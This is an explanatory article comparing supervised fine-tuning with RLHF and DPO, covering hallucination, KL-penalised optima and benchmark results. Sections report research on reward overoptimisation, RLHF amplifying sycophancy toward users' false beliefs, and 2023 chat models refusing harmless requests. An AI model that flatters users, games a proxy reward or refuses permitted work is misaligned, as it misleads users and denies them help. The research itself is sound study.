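In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that even correct demonstrations can teach a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. According to The Decoder's report, one of his examples was a demonstration that gives the genre of *Star Wars* as "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to give answers it has learned. Another demonstration might give *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. A model that never learned the title is then trained to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer. The person who writes the demonstration can't tell which case applies because they don't know which facts the model learned in pretraining.

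Goldberg adds that the model might just memorise the title, which would do no harm. But if it generalises, it learns to produce a plausible title whether or not it knows the right one. On this account, an SFT model that generalises better hallucinates more, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that SFT generalises poorly. Demonstrations can include "I don't know", but Schulman thought only reinforcement learning could teach a model when to say it. Goldberg went further and wrote that developers "must" use reinforcement learning for questions that rely on the model's knowledge.

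Experiments have confirmed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts harms a model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated a 2024 study led by Gekhman. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under every variation of the prompt, and as unknown if it answered correctly under none. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before the training. Accuracy reached 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

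Schulman's explanation may be wrong, though. If training on unknown facts teaches a habit of guessing, the form of those facts shouldn't matter much. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million facts about realistically named places, but by at most four points after a million facts about randomly labelled ones. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

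Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored in the model. They prevented most of the damage by adding a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of a copy saved after one epoch. This cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but the training was otherwise ordinary SFT.

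Their experiments measure forgetting, whereas Schulman was describing what a model does when it never knew the answer. A model could also learn to guess only about places with strange labels, which would leave its answers about Milan unchanged. Some evidence also supports his account. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to answer questions they didn't know. *PRISM* (2026) summarises another 2024 finding, that training on facts a model has stored only weakly can lead it to give generic answers even when it has the relevant knowledge.

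Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a closer test of Schulman's idea on real chat data. They split the answers to 3,468 prompts into separate claims, asked the base model several questions about each factual claim, and used another model to remove the claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall. If too little remained, they replaced the answer with a refusal. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the result and had it write 500 short biographies. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% when the model was trained on the original answers.

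Much of this improvement came from the model declining to answer. It refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from four before, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half. It also refused some questions it should have answered, and 30 of 541 prompts on a test of following instructions, mostly creative-writing tasks. Training on the base model's own answers to keep the model within its knowledge didn't help, because those answers already contained false claims.

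Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the demonstrations and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the 302 refusals. With known claims only, the model refused 214 biographies and 52% of its claims had support. With half known and half unknown, it refused 13 and 40% of its claims had support, almost the same percentage as with unknown claims only. For the refusals to teach the model to hold back, the other answers had to stay within its knowledge. This supports Schulman's view that demonstrations can teach guessing, but it contradicts the claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model when to refuse. SFT did so here, although imprecisely and with a lot of preparation for each base model.

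### The demonstrators' ceiling

Ross and colleagues' bounds compare the copy with the expert, and a copy that makes no errors does only as well as the expert. In SFT, the expert is a group of demonstrators, including careless ones, so a perfect copy would write answers of their average quality. Stiennon and colleagues' results are consistent with this limit. People usually preferred the human-written summaries to those of the supervised models, but preferred the summaries of models trained on feedback to the human-written ones.

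A model that copies people can still outperform them if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten people each get 70% of historical dates right, but their errors differ. A model that copies them perfectly gives the right date 70% of the time and various wrong dates the other 30%. If the software always picks the most probable date, the answer is right every time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a similar effect in school maths, where taking the most common final answer from several attempts raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. This doesn't work when the demonstrators share a misconception. It also helps less with summaries, because there is no single right answer to agree on. Stiennon and colleagues' supervised models always chose the most probable token, but their summaries stayed below the human level.

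The ceiling also limits how a model answers more than what it knows. A contractor who knows no chemistry can write a clear, well-organised answer about cooking, and the model may then explain a chemical reaction just as clearly, using what it learned in pretraining. The contractor's limits matter more for skills the model has to learn from the demonstrations, such as deciding what to leave out of a summary.

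Developers can raise the ceiling by having a stronger model write the demonstrations, but the developers of the strongest model have no better one to copy. They can instead generate several answers and train on the best, although this relies on someone's judgement of which answer is best. The ceiling therefore matters most when people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Foster and colleagues point to tasks where the reverse is true, such as a robot grasping an object, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to describe with a reward.

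### Which problems better data would solve

Filtering would remove weak demonstrations, and collecting several answers to each prompt would restore some variety. Data can also reduce exposure bias and hallucination, but only if the developer fits it to the model being trained. Teaching a model to recover from mistakes seems to require examples of its own mistakes, and teaching it not to guess requires knowing which facts it has learned. The demonstration about *Solo* harms one model but not another, so no fixed set of human-written answers is right for every model.

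The other problems come from the objective. However good the demonstrations are, the SFT loss gives word choice the same weight as facts, provides no signal that an answer is bad, and trains the model only to match the demonstrators. More data and larger models can make the first two problems less serious by bringing the model closer to its demonstrators, but they don't raise the level it is trained to reach. To train for better answers than anyone has demonstrated, a developer needs some way to judge the answers the model produces.

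## What training on preferences adds

RLHF can aim higher than the demonstrations, but it also differs from SFT in other ways. Explanations often run four separate additions together:

1. People judge answers instead of writing them, which is often easier.
2. The feedback comes in degrees and can count against an answer.
3. Training corrects answers that the model itself produced.
4. The reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled.

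DPO also learns from people's judgements and lowers the probability of rejected answers. But it trains on a fixed set of compared answers, so it doesn't correct what the model currently produces and can't use unlabelled prompts.

### What each addition does

If one contractor in ten writes excellent explanations, SFT trains the model to write an excellent one about a tenth of the time. The other nine contractors may still recognise an excellent explanation, and their comparisons will then favour it. Rafailov and colleagues give the similar example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers on the subject. Comparisons solve this only if the judges know the belief is false. If half of them share the misconception and choose accordingly, the correct and incorrect answers each win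 half the time, and the reward model learns to score them equally.

One comparison records only which answer won, but many comparisons together show by how much. In reinforcement learning, the score then determines the size and direction of each update. DPO gets a similar effect from the slope of its loss, which for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}$$

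The bracket makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more probable and the rejected answer $y_l$ less probable. The factor in front sets the size of the change. It is 0.88 when the implicit scores $\hat r$ misrank the pair by two points and 0.12 when they rank it correctly by two points, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could make the model's text degenerate.

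DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so training can have the unwanted effect of making both less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss has improved, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared.

RLHF would score some of those answers, because it keeps sampling from the model as it changes. This also reduces exposure bias, and unlike DAgger it doesn't need an expert to write the right continuation. *WPO* (2024) tries to get some of the same benefit from a fixed dataset by giving more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. In its experiments, a mixture of the model's own answers and other models' answers worked best, and using the model's own answers mattered more for the rejected answers than for the preferred ones.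 That makes sense, since training a model not to give an answer does little if the model would never have given that answer anyway.

The reward model can score answers to unlabelled prompts, which saves people from judging the answers produced during training. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this helps most when the comparisons cover a narrow range of answers, because the reward model can generalise beyond that range while DPO has to rely on the pairs it was given. The benefit depends on the reward model scoring unfamiliar answers correctly.

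### The best possible model under a KL penalty

RLHF's penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right]$$

Consider the model that multiplies each answer's SFT probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

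Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the SFT probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the best model under this objective.

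Suppose the SFT model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.50, 2.96 and 5.46, and dividing each result by their total of 8.92 gives the new probabilities.

| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Average reward |
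|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 |

With a weak penalty, an answer that the SFT model gave one time in ten becomes almost the only answer. But the preference stage only reweights answers that the SFT model could already give, so an answer with an SFT probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

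The effect on very rare answers is less clear. Suppose a fourth answer has a reward of 3 and an SFT probability of one in a million. Its probability at the optimum is about 0.005% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 18% with $\beta = 0.1$. In practice, a training run with only a few samples per prompt would probably never sample it.

Real training is also less restricted than the formula suggests, because a neural network doesn't store a separate probability for every answer. Rewarding clear explanations on one prompt can make them more common on others. The model also samples from its updated probabilities, so as good answers become common, it may start to produce better ones that build on them. These effects are unlikely to help with a fact the base model never learned, since the model could state it only by a lucky guess.

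Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this solution. They rearranged it to express an answer's reward in terms of the optimal model's probabilities and the term $\beta \log Z$. That term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The resulting DPO loss doesn't require calculating $Z$, which is a sum over every possible answer.

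### How a reward model can help without new information

DPO's derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. If they also use the same comparisons, RLHF's reward model and sampling seem unnecessary. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it is calculated from, and may lose some. Answers sampled from the assistant don't add any information either, because the reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons.

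RLHF and DPO provably give the same result if training finds the exact optimum and the policy and reward networks can represent the same set of reward functions. These assumptions are strong, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods can have different optima when a condition implicit in DPO's derivation fails.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one set of models with ordinary DPO and another with online DPO. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the assistant, and ran DPO on the summaries with the highest and lowest scores. Both sets started from the same SFT model and used the same loss and settings, so only the training data differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher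 across different amounts of preference data. It also improved models already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human judgements.

One proposed explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, which it could learn from a few examples. To produce routes, it has to know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model may therefore learn from a few thousand comparisons what an assistant couldn't learn directly from the same data. Reinforcement learning then uses additional computation to train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

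According to this reply, the reward model adds no information but makes better use of the information by favouring simple rules. Similarly, a straight line and a complicated curve can both fit ten points on a graph, but if the true relationship is a line, the line will predict the next point better. Reward models are usually as large as the assistants they train, so they aren't forced to learn simple rules. Swamy and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions anyway. Researchers still dispute why neural networks do this.

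If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online DPO improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test. The models hadn't reached the highest possible score, since another pass of ordinary DPO brought a slight improvement.

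Other results are consistent with this. A reward model much smaller than the assistant was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the assistant. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than the implicit reward in DPO, which has to be encoded in probabilities for individual tokens. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already found that the implicit reward generalised less well to unfamiliar data than ordinary reward models did. Shi, Song and colleagues' *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, constructs a case where RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. In that case the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few features of an answer. Under other conditions, DPO or online DPO can do better.

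The experiments give less support to the idea that unlabelled prompts are valuable in themselves. When Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the SFT dataset, nearly tripling the number used for online DPO, the win rate barely improved. But the added prompts were for the same kind of summary as the others, so the result doesn't show what happens when new prompts are for different tasks, as they often were for InstructGPT.

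Researchers also disagree about the value of training a model on its own answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset alone could explain why online methods did better. Models trained on fixed pairs were better at telling which of two answers was better, but worse at writing answers, than models trained on their own answers. The study concludes that sampling from the model is pivotal. Swamy and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain how samples without new human labels can help. The two accounts are compatible if sampling is how the assistant learns to write the kind of answers that the reward model can already score correctly as good.

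### When a higher score means a worse answer

The main objection to RLHF is that it maximises a reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1, but gives C a 2 because it is long and flattering, when it also deserves 0. As $\beta$ decreases, the average score keeps rising, but the average true quality, which equals B's probability, rises only from 0.40 in the SFT model to 0.47 at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 0.33 at $\beta = 0.5$ and almost to zero at $\beta = 0.1$.

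Researchers call this overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overoptimised model can get high scores on new prompts as well, but the scores no longer measure quality.

A reward model can look accurate before this happens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two ordinary answers, each with a probability of 49%, and a third with a probability of 2%. The reward model ranks the two ordinary answers correctly and overrates only the third. A test on typical answers would show little sign of the error, but optimisation moves probability towards the third answer because it has the highest score.

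In the standard experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a large reward model stand in for people. This "gold" model, taken from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised assistants against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

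$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their scores peaked higher and at a larger $d$.

More comparisons also raised the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 barely helped. Four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score. SFT on demonstrations, by contrast, often benefits from repeated passes.

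The KL penalty was less useful than its usual justification suggests. At a given distance from the SFT model, it allowed a higher proxy score but did not improve the gold score. In effect, it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

A gold model only stands in for human judgement, and it may make the same mistakes as the models it labels for. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that stayed closer to human judgement. Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test would miss any bias present in both halves, such as a preference for long answers.

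DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how win rates changed with distance from the starting model under DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

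When a reward model is imperfect, true quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still perfect and optimisation does no harm. In the three-answer example, quality would fall from the start if C deserved −2. If the errors are random and independent of quality, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, true quality keeps rising at about half the rate of the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they saw must have another cause, such as errors that favour particular kinds of answer.

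### How far the data can support optimisation

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

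$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound is easier to understand as a limit on choosing the best of many answers. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean. Picking the best of $n$ answers shifts the model's distribution by a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$, so a KL limit of $K$ allows a choice among about $e^K$ answers. The number of comparisons is a separate limit, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. About $2pM$ of these are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no reason to choose any other answer.

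The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If one answer in a thousand is relevant, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 3.9. The bound also suggests that a developer should let $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller $K$ wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The highest true reward followed the predicted curve closely, even when noise changed a third of the labels. But with the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to $\log M$ fitted about as well as the predicted square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so the rule still has to be tested with reinforcement learning and human judges.

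### Flattery and length

Whether RLHF makes a model more flattering depends on how the reward model scores flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula for the optimal model to prompts in which the user states a false belief. Suppose the SFT model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score half a point higher than corrections. With $\beta = 0.5$, RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If the SFT model never agreed, the odds would stay at zero.

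They measured how often reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt and scoring them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreement had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so optimisation can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on which kind of answer scores higher. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it came from.

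The scores depend on how strongly people prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose people compare one agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate implies a lead of only 0.4 points, while a 1% win rate implies a deficit of 4.6, so the corrections score higher on average.

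Subtracting points for an unwanted feature can shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with reinforcement learning and penalised long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy. This is probably because caveats make answers longer and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

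The usual tests of reward models can't detect this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. Whether a correction works depends on which answers the assistant moves towards during optimisation, and those may be rare or absent in the test set. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked. They also note that in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) the reward model with the highest score on a standard benchmark produced the weakest assistant. They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward, at least briefly, and then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and flattery of its answers together.

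Sometimes the fault lies in what developers asked the judges to reward. In 2023, several chat models refused harmless requests such as how to "kill" a Linux process, and users blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert considers that explanation inaccurate. He says training methods and the developers' data guidelines together set the balance between caution and usefulness, and that later models refuse such requests less often.

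## Measured gains in helpfulness and accuracy

People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, a comparison that shows what RLHF adds to SFT. The often-quoted figure of 85% comes from a comparison with GPT-3, the base model, so it also includes the gains from SFT.

### What a win rate measures

A win rate doesn't show how much better the preferred answers are. A model that wins 73 of 100 comparisons might be slightly better on every prompt, with judges who sometimes miss the difference. Or it might be far better on 46 prompts and equally good on the other 54, where judges would pick it half the time by chance.

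Disagreement between judges also pulls win rates towards 50%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each contractor independently picks the better answer with probability $p$, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.726 when $p$ is about 0.84. A model that was better on every prompt would then win only 84% of comparisons, and a win rate of 73.4% would mean that it was better on about 85% of prompts. This calculation is rough because some pairs are easier to judge than others. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 is slightly above the calculated maximum of 84%, probably because a base model's failures are easy to spot.

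The measured gains also depend on the judges' instructions. OpenAI's contractors prioritized helpfulness when they ranked answers for training, but Ouyang and colleagues asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues had made a similar comparison two years earlier on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. They fine-tuned models of several sizes on about 123,000 posts to reproduce the summaries of 24 to 48 tokens that the posts' writers had added. Hired labellers made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which the researchers used to train the SFT models further with RLHF. To test a model, labellers compared its summaries with the Reddit users' own.

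People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these results imply that people would prefer the small feedback model to the large SFT model about 67% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model beat the human summaries in about 70% of comparisons. The human writers were ordinary Reddit users summarising their own posts, so their summaries are easier to beat than professionally edited ones.

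The feedback models had also learned to write longer summaries. To see how much this helped them, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the labellers' choices in which each system has a quality $s$ and length $\ell$ has its own effect:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Setting the last term to zero predicts the win rate for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

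This third may not all be bias. Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models did better on all four, especially coverage, which is easier to achieve with more words. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the human summaries. But the reward model favoured length more than people did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the improved version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

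The feedback models scored slightly lower than the SFT models on ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. But people often preferred the feedback models' summaries to the human ones, so similarity to the human summary was no longer a useful measure of quality.

Labellers also spent thousands of hours on comparisons for the feedback models, while the SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written for free. A fair test would have paid the same labellers to write demonstrations for the same number of hours, but Stiennon and colleagues found this too expensive. Their result shows that adding comparisons to ordinary demonstrations helps a great deal, but not that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than writing excellent demonstrations.

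### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues then had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles, without training them on any. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary (models have 6.7 billion parameters) | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT on Reddit, then human feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
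| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

At this size, SFT on Reddit data made the model slightly worse at summarising news than the base model, but further training on human feedback about Reddit summaries made it better than the base model. It then summarised news nearly as well as a model fine-tuned on news, with summaries that were little more than half as long.

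Length also accounts for part of this gain. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the Reddit SFT model's. For these two models, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.38 to 0.87 points, so length could explain between a fifth and a half of the 0.84-point difference.

The human-written news summaries are a weak standard, since labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to them. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the preference was especially strong. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. Being rated almost as good as these summaries is therefore weaker evidence that a model summarises news well than the same result against carefully written references would be.

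### InstructGPT against its SFT baseline

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. The 73.4% figure comes from the 175-billion-parameter models, tested on prompts from held-out customers. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 carefully chosen worked examples before each prompt, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%, so a good prompt removes part of the apparent gain over a base model.

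In this experiment, the choice of demonstrations made about as much difference as RLHF did. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions added, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT baseline, and the T0 model won 26.8%. The baseline, trained on about 13,000 prompts, therefore beat both models by about as much as InstructGPT beat the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues think the academic data were too unlike real requests. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

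The 73.4% doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because of the differences in starting model and prompts described earlier.

The contractors who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their personal tastes. To check, OpenAI hired other people from the same agencies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These new judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models also predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The model had evidently not overfitted much to individuals. But new judges from the same agencies may share the old ones' general preferences, such as for longer or more cautious answers. The 73.4% figure is also not adjusted for length.

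### Truthfulness by stage

For some customer requests, such as summarising a document, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. According to OpenAI, GPT-3 made something up in 41.4% of its answers to such requests, the SFT model in 7.8% and InstructGPT in 17.2%. InstructGPT therefore made things up less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues report 21% for InstructGPT, with results pooled across model sizes, which would make the increase over SFT larger.

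Short answers may partly explain this, since they leave less room for invention. On a different test, people rated the SFT model the least toxic but liked its answers least, which led Ouyang and colleagues to suspect that it was giving very short or degenerate answers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT did better than the SFT model when given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. Its answers were true 71.2% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the SFT model, and both true and informative 68.9% of the time, compared with 27.1%. A second prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With that prompt, InstructGPT's answers were true less often than the SFT model's (61.0% compared with 85.2%) but both true and informative more often (31.5% compared with 20.6%).

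Both sets of results would make sense if the preference stage made the model more willing to give a definite answer. That would help on tests that count evasive answers as failures but could hurt on tests where the model can fail only by adding something false, so a single accuracy figure would obscure the difference.

### Losses on academic benchmarks

The preference stage also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

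| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

RLHF by itself lowered scores by 14 points on SQuAD and nearly 13 on translation, relative to SFT. Mixing in next-token training on ordinary text, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, reversed all of the drop on SQuAD and most of it on translation, and made little difference to people's preferences. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. On the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

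The loss on DROP came almost entirely from SFT, and it may have reflected the form of the answers more than ability. DROP scores are based on how closely the words match a short expected answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct reply. When the prompt included four worked examples, the SFT model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3.

### Scores after each stage in Olmo 3

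InstructGPT is now almost five years old, and the developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish results for each stage of training, though some open projects do. Of the six base models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 came with public checkpoints from every stage of later training.

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most detailed scores. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built the Olmo 3 models in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think models write out long reasoning first. All of them go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, the same three stages as Tülu 3.

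The preference data came from models instead of people. In the simplest pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. This assumes that the larger model's answer is better. For the Instruct models, the developers added a similar number of pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models.

The table shows how many points each score rose or fell between the end of SFT and the end of DPO. The figures for Instruct 32B are from an updated version, Olmo 3.1.

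| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 7B | Think 32B | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | +21.5 | +27.5 | +6.7 | +9.5 | Rises |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | +13.2 | +15.1 | +5.1 | +4.5 | Rises |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | +4.2 | +4.8 | +3.9 | +3.9 | Rises |
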